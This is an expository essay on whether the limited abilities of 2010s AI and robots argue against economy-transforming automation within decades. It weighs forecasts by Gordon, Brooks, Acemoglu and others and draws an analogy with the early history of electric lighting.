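# Whether the narrowness of today's AI and robots is evidence against transformative automation within decades

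## The question and the terms it needs

Since the early 2010s, economists, roboticists and AI researchers have disagreed about how much human work machines will take over in the coming decades, and about what can be inferred from the machines of the day. The AI programs and robots of the 2010s did only one or a few things well. Many observers took this as a sign that no economic transformation was near. Others replied that electricity in the 1870s and computers in the 1940s were just as limited a few decades before they changed the economy. The dispute is about evidence, but part of it comes from ambiguous terms. "Narrow," "transformation" and "soon" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plausible under one can be false under another.

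### The dispute in the 2010s

The machines in question were well known. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Apple released the voice assistant Siri the same year, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players of the board game Go. Robots had been welding and painting in car factories for decades.

Some forecasters expected machines like these to displace workers on a very large scale. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier on nine traits of those occupations, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. Those scoring above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of American employment, and Frey and Osborne thought machines could do those jobs within "perhaps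 a decade or two." They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

At a 2017 conference in Silicon Valley, covered by Knowledge at Wharton, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity." Another speaker, Dileep George of the robotics startup Vicarious, described a game-playing system that went wrong when someone made the colors on the screen 2 percent brighter. Skeptics gave more weight to failures like this than to claims like Ng's. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks complained of "hysteria" about AI and jobs. In 2018 the economist Robert Gordon pointed to robots that struggled with stairs, door handles and laundry.

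The economic statistics seemed to support the skeptics' view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reported that American output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, when AI was improving fastest.

### Three things that "narrow" can mean

The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used the term "Narrow AI" for work on specific applications such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. Each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had managed to turn a solution for one into a general solution. A *narrow system* is a machine or program that does one task or a small family of tasks and that engineers must rebuild or retrain to do others.

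That definition no longer fits the large language models of the 2020s, because a single model can write, translate and program. Their remaining narrowness is *uneven capability*: they do some hard tasks better than people and fail at some easy ones.

Even for the older machines, though, "AI is narrow" could refer to what a system achieves in a test, how many tasks one system covers, or how much of the economy uses it. Image recognition shows how much these can differ. In the ImageNet contest, where programs had to identify what a photograph showed, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, slightly better than the human rate of about 5 percent. Coverage barely moved, since a program that labels photographs cannot translate a sentence or steer a car. Use was even further behind. James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute told the 2017 conference that only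 about 20 percent of firms had adopted AI, and those only in a few areas. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so the share using image recognition must have been lower. Asked why, 41 percent of the companies said they were not convinced it would pay.

Robots became common in car manufacturing without becoming any less narrow. General Motors brought in its first robot in 1961. By 1990, robots had taken over welding and painting in car plants, according to Gordon's *Will Robots and AI Revolutionize Productivity Growth?* (2021).

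The distinction affects which evidence counts against a claim. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is an estimate of what machines could do. Weak productivity growth in the same decade does not refute it, because productivity depends on what firms have put to use.

### Diffusion and complementary investment

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from first working use to common use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which is based on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes diffusion from two earlier stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins only after that, first with a few early adopters and later as people and organizations change their habits.

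Much of the delay comes from *complementary investment*, the redesign, training and new equipment that a user needs before a new technology becomes profitable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms installing large business-planning software almost always spend several times more on reorganizing work and training staff than on the hardware and software. Their example of how long this can take is online shopping, which made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement about it, and was approaching 10 percent two decades later. In between, retailers had to build a distribution network and customers had to learn a new way of buying.

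Forecasters can easily misunderstand each other if they do not separate capability (what AI can do) from diffusion (how widely it is used). Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public. They gave respondents three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and told them that the scenarios described only capability, not diffusion. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve.

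### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions, however useful, never show up in national statistics. The ones that do are usually *general-purpose technologies*, which meet three criteria set out by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: most industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Computers, for example, spread to banks, airlines, factories and shops, and computing power doubled repeatedly for decades. The steam engine shows how one invention can prompt others. Its most important early job was pumping water out of coal mines, but it led to better factory machinery, railroads and steamships, and eventually to standard time, which railroad managers needed for their schedules.

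These criteria don't require any single machine to be versatile. An electric motor only turns a shaft, but nearly every industry has shafts to turn. A technology can therefore be general even if every device built on it is narrow, provided that adapting it to the next use is cheap. Opinions differed on whether this was true of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought machine learning had the potential to meet all three criteria, since so many tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending a product, involve some kind of prediction. Gordon rated AI below computers in this respect because skilled engineers had to custom-build every application with its own data.

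### Two measures of productivity

*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked, while *total factor productivity* is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Suppose a warehouse replaces half its workers with robots that cost as much each year as the wages it saves, and ships the same number of parcels. Its labor productivity doubles, but its total factor productivity stays the same and nobody is richer. Some forecasts of AI's effects use the first measure and others use the second, so two figures may not be comparable, whether they look far apart or close together.

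Automating one occupation does little to raise a country's labor productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving vehicles. In 2016, about 3.5 million Americans drove for a living, out of 122 million private-sector workers outside farming. If automation cut the number of drivers to 1.5 million and everything else stayed the same, 120 million people would produce what 122 million had, a 1.7 percent gain in labor productivity. Spread over ten years, that is 0.17 percent a year. The change would be historic for drivers but hard to detect in the national accounts. A technology's effect on the whole economy therefore depends heavily on whether it reaches many industries and leads to further inventions there.

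The same three economists also checked how well past productivity growth predicts future growth. In American data since 1948, an extra percentage point of annual growth in one decade was associated with less than a tenth of a point of extra annual growth in the next, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The slump after 2005 was therefore a poor reason to expect another slow decade.

### Two sizes of outcome

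*Transformative automation* means automation that changes the economy at least as much as electrification did. That is a lower bar than it may sound. Chad Syverson, writing in 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimates that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Compounded, that leaves output per hour roughly a tenth to a third higher than it would otherwise have been. Electrification completely changed people's work and homes, but it didn't cause a startling jump in economic growth in any single year.

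*Explosive growth* is a much stronger outcome. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as a year in which world output exceeds its highest previous level by more than 30 percent, roughly ten times the usual pace. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a crash doesn't count. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in under three years. The models that predict this assume AI can replace people in most or all economic tasks. If some essential tasks still need people, they become *weak links*, which limit the output of the whole process however fast the rest runs.

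*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published forecasts as paths for world output. The last column below shows the result of compounding the paper's growth rates.

| Scenario | Growth of world output | Output in 2035 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% a year | 1.23 |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist: about 1% more output in total after ten years | 2.19% a year | 1.24 |
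| 7% more output after ten years | 2.74% a year | 1.31 |
| Machines become perfect substitutes for labor | Rises steadily from 2.07% to 18% a year by 2045 | about 1.8 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | about 9.6 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is so wide that evidence against one forecast may have no bearing on another. A persistent weak link could rule out 30 percent growth but still allow a change the size of electrification. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of about 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent without that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, calculates that the difference would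 make the American economy about 25 percent larger in 2050, a change on the scale of electrification and far short of explosive growth.

### Years and decades

The forecasts differ in timing as much as in size. Aschenbrenner's forecast is for the end of this decade, Frey and Osborne looked ten or twenty years ahead, and Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050 separately.

Economic change can arrive within a few years only if the machines are already nearly good enough and firms are already reorganizing around them. A forecast for several decades ahead requires neither, because engineers have time to remove today's limits and users have time to make their complementary investments afterwards. The same observation can therefore be strong evidence against the short forecast and almost none against the long one. A robot's failure to fold laundry in 2018 was good evidence that robots would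 not be doing the housework in 2020. It was much weaker evidence about 2045, because one would expect clumsy robots in 2018 whether or not capable ones were coming 27 years later. Statisticians express this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is close to one, the observation should barely change one's confidence in the hypothesis.

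### Four positions

Gordon and Brooks take present limits as evidence against transformation, because machines that cannot cope with ordinary variation are a long way from doing most jobs, and progress on games and photographs is weak evidence of when they will. Those who compare AI with early electricity and early computers give present limits little weight, because technologies that later changed the economy looked similarly limited at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become broadly useful but, as Prospect summarizes their argument, to take decades rather than months to transform most fields. Others think AI will move faster than earlier technologies did. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, considers this possible because computers raised productivity sooner than steam had, although AI, too, will require a broad reorganization of the economy.

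These positions sometimes lead to the same predictions. Someone persuaded by Gordon and someone persuaded by Narayanan could both expect unremarkable productivity growth through 2030, so such growth would not show which of them was right about 2050.

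## The case that present limits count against transformation

Robert Gordon, Rodney Brooks and the economist Daron Acemoglu have all argued that the limits of existing machines justify modest expectations for the future. Gordon compares recent inventions with those of the late nineteenth century, Brooks draws on fifty years in AI and robotics, and Acemoglu estimates how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each. Some of their evidence only describes what machines could do at a given date. Their evidence about how fast machines improve, or why certain problems should stay hard, matters more for a forecast of several decades.

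### Gordon on inventions since 1970

Gordon's doubts about AI are part of a broader argument about economic history. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a summary of his book of that year, Gordon (2016) argued that growth comes in bursts because some inventions matter far more than others. Electricity and the internal combustion engine, both from the late nineteenth century, changed almost everything people did. Inventions since 1970 have mostly improved entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while progress in food, clothing, housing, transport and health has slowed.

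Gordon's phrase "narrow sphere of human activity" refers to the areas of life a technology has changed, not the range of tasks a system can do. A computer can do many different jobs, but in his view it has done little to improve housing or transport.

American productivity figures fit this account. Output per hour grew 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Education and additional equipment contributed about the same amount to growth in each period, so the difference came from total factor productivity, which Gordon treats as the best available measure of innovation. It grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two.

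Robert Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow 1.20 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. He set aside the years from 1994 to 2004, when growth reached 2.26 percent, because he thought the switch from paper and card catalogs to software was unlikely to be repeated. Growth in the other years since 1970 averaged 1.38 percent, and he subtracted 0.18 points because education levels were rising more slowly. The calculation doesn't address AI directly, but it assumes that no new technology will raise growth as office computers did around 2000. The forecast is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that AI and robots won't do so.

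One reason came from the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work Gordon cites. Services make up about 80 percent of the economy, and many service jobs, such as cooking, serving food and cleaning, have hardly changed in centuries. Clark also calculated that more than 80 percent of corporate research spending is in industries that produce less than 5 percent of output. On those figures, most industries get very little research aimed at their own work. That matters less if AI is a general-purpose technology, because research in one industry could then change many others.

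### Gordon on robots and AI

Factories had been using robots for sixty years when Gordon lectured in Tokyo in March 2021, but he argued that outside factories robots were still bad at anything that needs a human hand. A person can pick up a paper cup of water without dropping it or squeezing the water out, but a robot has only the responses in its program. In Amazon's warehouses, robots moved the shelves while people picked and packed the goods. A team in Singapore taught a robot to assemble an IKEA chair, but after a lot of programming it still took 20 minutes to do a job that took a person five.

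Gordon had used a similar example at a conference in Brussels, which The Irish Times covered. The Pentagon's research agency had held a contest in which robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and operate a power drill. He thought a person would need five minutes at most. The winning robot took 45 minutes, even with help by remote control, and the robots had particular trouble with door knobs.

These failures matter for his forecast because so many people work with their hands. By Gordon's count, 44 percent of jobs are low-paid manual ones that require dexterity and face-to-face contact, such as cooking, cleaning and personal care. He considered them beyond AI's capabilities. He also saw little change elsewhere, and in an interview with the trade publication SupplyChainBrain he spoke of "stasis" in offices, shops and factories.

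He granted that AI was useful for web searches, translation, credit ratings and reading medical scans. But each program handled only a few tasks, whereas an occupation usually combines many. AI could win at Go, where the rules define every possible move, but it was bad at helping customers with canceled flights, because their problems do not come from a fixed list. An image program could identify a pizza but had no concept of what a pizza is for.

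Gordon's most important claim about AI was that engineers had to custom-build every application, which is why he ranked AI below the computer. If that is true, the cost of bringing AI to the whole economy rises with every additional use. But he somewhat overstated the contrast with computers, since companies also paid specialists for decades to write and install their business software. His claim also describes AI less well now that one language model serves many applications.

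Gordon also pointed to low spending on AI and robots. In 2018, spending on AI came to $35 billion, including $10 billion for self-driving vehicles. That was less than 2 percent of the roughly $2 trillion that Americans spent on equipment, and less than half a percent of the world total. Robots accounted for $6.5 billion, or 0.6 percent of American equipment investment on a different measure, and about 2 percent within manufacturing. Citing research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, he assumed that each of America's 300,000 robots had displaced three workers, for a total of 900,000 lost jobs. The economy had added 62 million jobs since 1979.

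Such low investment helps explain why AI and robots had not yet raised national productivity. It is weak evidence about later decades, because even technologies that eventually take a large share of investment start with a tiny one. AI's share has risen steeply since 2018, though Gordon still has a public bet with Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity growth will stay modest in the 2020s.

### Brooks on performance and competence

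Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that many mistaken predictions about AI come from assuming that a machine that performs a task well has the broader competence a person would have. Someone who recognizes a game of Frisbee in a photograph almost certainly also knows what shape a Frisbee is and that it isn't food. A program can label the same photograph correctly but be unable to answer questions about either, so anyone who judges it as they would a person will expect far too much of it.

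Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, made the same point about humanoid robots that dance and turn somersaults, which he called "humanoid robot theater." They perform on hard floors and have been trained for exactly those floors and walls. A real house has towels lying around and doors with unfamiliar handles. Four-year-olds can open such doors on their first visit, but Brooks knew of no humanoid that could.

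Brooks also offers an explanation for why robot hands lag so far behind human ones. People can grasp things they cannot see and hold several small objects in one hand while moving them around. This requires sensing forces and reacting to them immediately. He says the usual training methods for robots ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, as if the robot were a character in a video game.

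Brooks reports that between 2018 and 2026, suction grippers, which lift objects with a soft cup and a vacuum, became much better at picking items out of jumbled piles, while hands with fingers improved very slowly. The cup bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it, so the software only has to choose where to place the cup, and images may be enough for that. This is stronger evidence than a failed demonstration, because it shows much less progress where touch matters than where it hardly does. Still, it is a single comparison, and a suction cup is much simpler than a hand.

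Brooks is confident that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, but his confidence covers only the next ten years. He is less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. If the data are the main problem, companies could start collecting better data well before the 2040s.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks put dates on what he expected from self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight. He had noticed that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. He promised to score himself every year until 2050. The table gives some of his predictions about robots and AI, with his comments from the January scorecard and a July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

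| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's assessment by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Happened in 2023, with large language models |
| A conversational agent that remembers long-term context and avoids repeating itself | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
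| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; will not be in use before 2028 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Will not happen before 2028, and probably not until much later |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress |
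| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open |

Brooks concluded in January that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and that, if anything, he had been slightly too optimistic. On whether he foresaw language models, he answers "no and yes." He had no idea that they would be the next major advance, but he had predicted that something big would arrive in 2023 or later and grow out of work already published, and the key paper had appeared in 2017.

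Brooks was also surprised by the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of 38 percent a year for eight years. Brooks calls this a very high rate for any complex technology. It fits poorly with his general view that people overestimate how fast technology is deployed.

His record needs careful reading. Most of the predictions are of the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they come out right even if the event never happens. They did well against the many people who expected such robots by the early 2020s, but they would be equally correct whether a technology arrived 15 years late or 50. The scoring also involves judgment. Brooks has a separate category for cases where a company seems to have delivered what he said would take longer but has delivered something else, such as a "driverless"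 service that relies on remote staff. Delays can also have non-technical causes. He attributes the lack of robots for elder care partly to funders, who did not pay for the basic research he had expected.

In 2025 Brooks published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which covers the period up to January 1, 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. He explains in the scorecard that the danger rises steeply with a robot's weight, so manufacturers are building lighter ones, which are too weak to support an elderly person. He expects researchers to explore replacements for today's neural networks without finding a clear winner by 2036. He also predicts that language models will need many added controls to limit their errors, and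 that the most useful models will be those that can show which data led to an answer. The other two predictions concern quantum computers and the companies that will decide the fate of self-driving cars in the United States.

None of the five covers the time after 2036. Brooks is also more hopeful about specialized machines than about humanoids. He thinks grippers designed for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts could each open an enormous market. Enough such machines could transform much manual work even if each one was narrow.

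### How long deployment takes

Brooks's most direct argument about the coming decades is that working technologies take a long time to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he distinguishes the time scales of research, hype, large-scale deployment and reshaping an economy. He writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image labeling until 2012. Hype can build within months. Software costs nothing to copy, but it typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely because businesses are slow to change how they work, and hardware takes longer still. He writes that technologies such as household electricity, air travel and container shipping each needed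 more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives another example from his own career. About forty years ago, he contributed to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots, but it took thirty years to start becoming practical.

If large-scale use of language models began in 2023, a fifty-year cycle would end in 2073, so a transformation in the 2040s would be decades early. A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, and suggested that AI might need ten years where the car had needed fifty. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different mistake" and that people had made it about every one of his examples. His warning is fair, but it does not answer whether the cycles have been getting shorter. Kishtainy observes that computers raised productivity sooner than steam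 did, which suggests that the cycles may have been shortening, as does the growth of Falcon 9.

Brooks mainly disputes when the changes will come, and has never denied that they could eventually be large. In Econlib's interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he made fun of a report that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo, because it was about one taxi making four trips a day on a fixed route with a person in the driver's seat. He then said that driverless cars would transform cities in the long run, just as ordinary cars had. Years earlier, in *Robotics*, he had told an audience that the world still underestimated the long-term effects of robots.

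### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024) gives skeptics a numerical estimate. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings on individual tasks add up across an economy. Total factor productivity rises by the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 2 percent.

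Acemoglu filled in the formula with four estimates:

1. About 20 percent of the work in the economy, measured by its value, is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or make it much faster.
2. Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that exposed work within ten years. Multiplied by the first figure, this gives 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs where businesses use it, the average of the results of two early studies, on writing and customer service.
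4. Labor makes up about 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives about 0.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, stressed that this is the gain over a decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. The draft also gave a lower estimate, below 0.55 percent, to account for the early studies having covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. In May, Acemoglu revised the main figure from 0.71 to 0.66 percent.

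Acemoglu's first input fixes AI's abilities at their level when he wrote. He took the share of job tasks that AI could speed up from a study of language models of GPT-4's generation, and held it constant for ten years. The 27 percent saving is similarly limited because it comes from the tools of the early 2020s. Only the 23 percent figure is a forecast, and it covers which tasks will become profitable to automate, not which will become possible.

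Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate increases in several of them can raise the result sharply. If AI could help with 40 percent of the work instead of 20, the ten-year gain would double to 1.4 percent. If the profitable share and the labor saving doubled as well, the gain would be about 5.7 percent, or nearly 0.6 points a year. Karger and colleagues list two estimates of this size that other economists obtained with similar methods, one of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3 points, and describe Acemoglu's as the most skeptical view. His figure covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out whatever AI might add by speeding up research. It also covers only ten years, so it is not a forecast for the 2040s.

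### Level, rate and cause

Much of this evidence concerns how capable machines were on a particular date. That shows how far they have to go, but a forecast also depends on how fast they are improving. The IKEA robot, for example, took 20 minutes to complete its assembly, four times as long as a person, so its speed would have to double twice for it to catch up. That would take four years if robots double their speed every two years, and forty if each doubling takes twenty. The 20-minute result is compatible with both rates.

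Gordon's figures on AI spending, his list of things robots could not do and the 20 percent in Acemoglu's calculation are all evidence about the state of AI and robots at one point in time, not about how fast they are improving. Acemoglu states his result as growth per year, so it looks like a rate of improvement, but it measures how fast businesses would adopt AI whose abilities stay the same.

Arguments about the rate of improvement bear directly on what could happen within decades. Brooks wrote in 2018 that widely used robot hands had not improved in forty years, and his fifty-year rule concerns how fast technology spreads. Gordon ended his Tokyo lecture with a suggestion from *MIT Technology Review* that AI might be at the end of a revolution instead of the beginning, because computer hardware was improving more slowly. But rates change, which weakens these arguments. By Gordon's figures,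 someone who extended the trend of 1890 to 1920 would have forecast growth of 1.5 percent a year and failed to foresee the fifty fastest years in the record.

An argument that identifies a lasting cause of difficulty gives a reason to expect slow progress to continue. Examples are Brooks's claim about touch, Acemoglu's point about tasks without a clear measure of success, and Gordon's claim that engineers must build every AI application separately. Such an argument holds only while that cause persists. Gordon's lost most of its force within a few years, once companies could adapt one language model to many uses. Brooks's would lose its force if robots learned to handle unfamiliar objects well from video alone, or if engineers gave them a good sense of touch.

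## The case from electricity in the 1870s

In 1879 the British engineer William Preece published calculations that he believed proved electricity from a central station could never replace gas in the home. He based them on the laws of the electric circuit, so the obstacle seemed lasting and not just a weakness of the lamps then on sale. Three years later Thomas Edison opened a power station that lit part of lower Manhattan. People who give little weight to AI's present limits often cite early electricity, and Preece's mistake is some of their best evidence.

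The argument starts from the mid-1870s, when people used electricity to send telegrams, plate metal and run a few glaring lamps. Fifty years later, most American homes had electric light, and electric motors drove most factory machinery. An observer in 1875 who concluded from electricity's few uses that it would never matter much would have been badly wrong. The AI programs of the 2010s also had few uses, and by the same reasoning, that was weak evidence that AI would matter little by the 2040s. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, whom van der Kooij (2015) quotes in *The Invention of the Electric Light*, write that general-purpose technologies often start as something nobody would call general-purpose, as the steam engine did.

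The history of the electric lamp strengthens the argument because the skeptics of the 1870s could cite prices, failed prototypes and a formula, as well as electricity's few uses.

### Lamps too bright for a room

According to Silvanus Thompson's biography *Life of Lord Kelvin*, electric light was rare outside theaters, magic-lantern shows and a few lighthouses until about 1877. These lights were all arc lamps, in which two carbon rods carrying a current touch and then draw slightly apart, and the current crosses the gap through brightly glowing particles. A gas street lamp gave 16 candlepower, but George Deacon, Liverpool's city engineer, reported that an ordinary arc lamp could not run efficiently below 1,000.

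Arc lamps therefore paid only where someone wanted a lot of light in one place. Higgs, in *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* (1879), estimated that in a large undivided space they cost between a twentieth and a half as much as gas. At a railway goods station in Paris, each lamp gave as much light as 52 gas jets and cost as much as 22. They also suited silk mills and dye works, because workers could tell colors apart at night. But in a room that needed only a 20-candle burner, gas was cheaper.

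Deacon, whose report Higgs reprinted, thought that even the comparisons that favored electric light were misleading, because they gave the cost per candle and an arc lamp wastes much of its light on the ground nearest to it. He calculated that 125 gas lamps totaling 2,000 candles would light a circle 500 feet across better than a single 6,000-candle arc lamp at its center. On the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris, 32 arc lamps of a simpler type cost just over a pound an hour. Gas at Liverpool prices would have lit the street equally well for three shillings and fourpence, a sixth as much.

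Deacon also saw that this would change if somebody could make each electric light much weaker without raising the cost of the light. Electricity would then be far cheaper than gas. Contemporaries called this "subdividing" the electric light, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. A London columnist, whose piece a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *The Electric Light*, declared the problem solved because six small lamps lit a large room at the printing office of *The Times*. A household needed even smaller lamps that could be turned off one at a time without affecting the rest.

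The obvious candidate was the incandescent lamp, in which a current heats a solid conductor until it glows. Inventors had been patenting such lamps since the 1840s, but none had given practical results by 1877, when the French engineer Hippolyte Fontaine reviewed them in a treatise. Sowa has published parts of it online as *Excerpts from Hippolyte Fontaine, Electric lighting*. One Russian model held five carbon rods, each lasting about two hours, and when one burned through, a small hammer fell onto the next. A linen merchant in St. Petersburg who had three of these lamps paid considerably more than gas would have cost, but he was content because gas spoiled his white cloth.

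Fontaine also thought the St. Petersburg Academy of Sciences had been prematurely optimistic about an earlier lamp of this kind. In 1874 the Academy gave its inventor, Alexander Lodyguine, a prize because it judged that the lamp had solved the problem of subdivision in the simplest possible way. Fontaine found "several capital errors" in the Academy's report and thought nothing could be less practical than the lamp.

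### The calculation against small lamps

Preece's paper, *The electric light*, appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine*, and Foussereau reviewed it for a French physics journal the same year. Preece concluded that if many lamps shared one supply, the energy reaching each would fall with the square of their number. With twice as many lamps, each would get a quarter of the energy and all of them together would get half as much as before, so dividing the light among many lamps would destroy most of it.

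A short calculation with Ohm's law gives the same result. Suppose a generator produces a fixed voltage E, and the generator and its wires together have a resistance r. Connect n lamps in parallel, so that each forms its own bridge between the two wires, and let each have a resistance R. The power reaching each lamp is

E²R / (R + nr)²

If R is much smaller than nr, the R inside the brackets is negligible, and the power per lamp falls as 1/n². If the lamps are connected in series, one after another in a single loop, the power per lamp is E²R / (r + nR)², which also falls as 1/n² once there are many lamps.

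Fontaine had already measured something similar. A battery that produced 80 units of light with one incandescent lamp produced only 30 in total with three, close to the inverse-square rule's prediction of about 27. The match is partly luck, since light is not proportional to power, but an engineer who knew both results could reasonably have thought that theory and experiment agreed. According to Deacon, most of the eminent people who had studied electricity mathematically, like Preece, considered subdivision unpromising.

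Preece's argument was weak because it assumed that the lamp's resistance, R, would stay small. Lamp makers used carbon rods thick enough to survive for a while, and thick rods have low resistance. The Academy's report had even praised carbon because a carbon rod could be fifteen times as thick as a platinum one and still produce the same heat. Preece's conclusion was correct for such lamps on a fixed-voltage supply, but not for electric light in general.

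### Edison's answer

But if R is much larger than nr, the same formula gives a power per lamp close to E²/R, however many lamps are connected. Edison therefore wanted lamps of high resistance, wired in parallel to a generator and mains of very low resistance. According to Schroeder's *History of Electric Light* (1923), he made his first experimental lamp in 1878. In 1879 he made a high-resistance platinum lamp, then a version of it in a vacuum, and on October 21 a lamp with a thin carbon filament.

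The table applies the formula to a 100-volt generator that, together with its wires, has a resistance of 1 ohm.

| | Lamps of 1 ohm | Lamps of 100 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Power reaching a single lamp | 2,500 watts | 98 watts |
| Power reaching each of ten lamps | 83 watts | 83 watts |
| Current for ten lamps | 91 amperes | 9.1 amperes |
| Power lost in generator and wires with ten lamps | 8,264 watts | 83 watts |

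Going from one lamp to ten cuts the power each lamp receives by 97 percent if the lamps have low resistance and by 16 percent if they have high resistance. Ten lamps of either kind receive the same power, but the generator and mains waste a hundred times as much when the lamps have low resistance. Edison still needed a generator and mains with lower resistance to power many more lamps. If their combined resistance fell to 0.05 ohms, a hundred of the 100-ohm lamps could each receive 91 watts.

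High resistance also saved copper, which was a large part of the cost of lighting a district. A lamp's power equals the square of its current times its resistance, so a 100-watt lamp of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes, while one of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere. The loss in the wires also depends on the square of the current. To keep that loss the same, the 1-ohm lamp needs wires with a hundredth of the resistance, which means a hundred times as much copper over the same distance. For a single lamp 50 meters from the generator and a loss of 5 watts, the 1-ohm lamp needs about 31 kilograms of copper, in wire roughly as thick as a pencil, while the 100-ohm lamp needs about 0.3 kilograms.

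Edison's laboratory was doing this kind of arithmetic around the time Preece's paper came out. The catalog entry for a *Technical Note, January 1879* describes calculations by Francis Upton, Edison's mathematician, for ratios of lamp resistance to generator resistance from 5 to 1 up to 4,000 to 1. The same notes contain resistances for lengths of copper wire and a table of the cost of electric light.

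### What contemporaries concluded

Edison's announcements had set off a panic in the shares of gas companies. By June 1879, with no lamp on the market, opinion had turned, and W. H. Stone published an article in the *Popular Science Review* called "The Collapse of the Electric Light." The article was more careful than its title. Stone wrote that the public had first expected too much and now probably expected too little. He considered electric light invaluable for lighthouses, military work and the stage, but inferior to good gaslight for ordinary purposes. All of this was true at the time, though Ptak, a bookseller who quotes the article at length, treats Stone as having dismissed electric light just before it succeeded.

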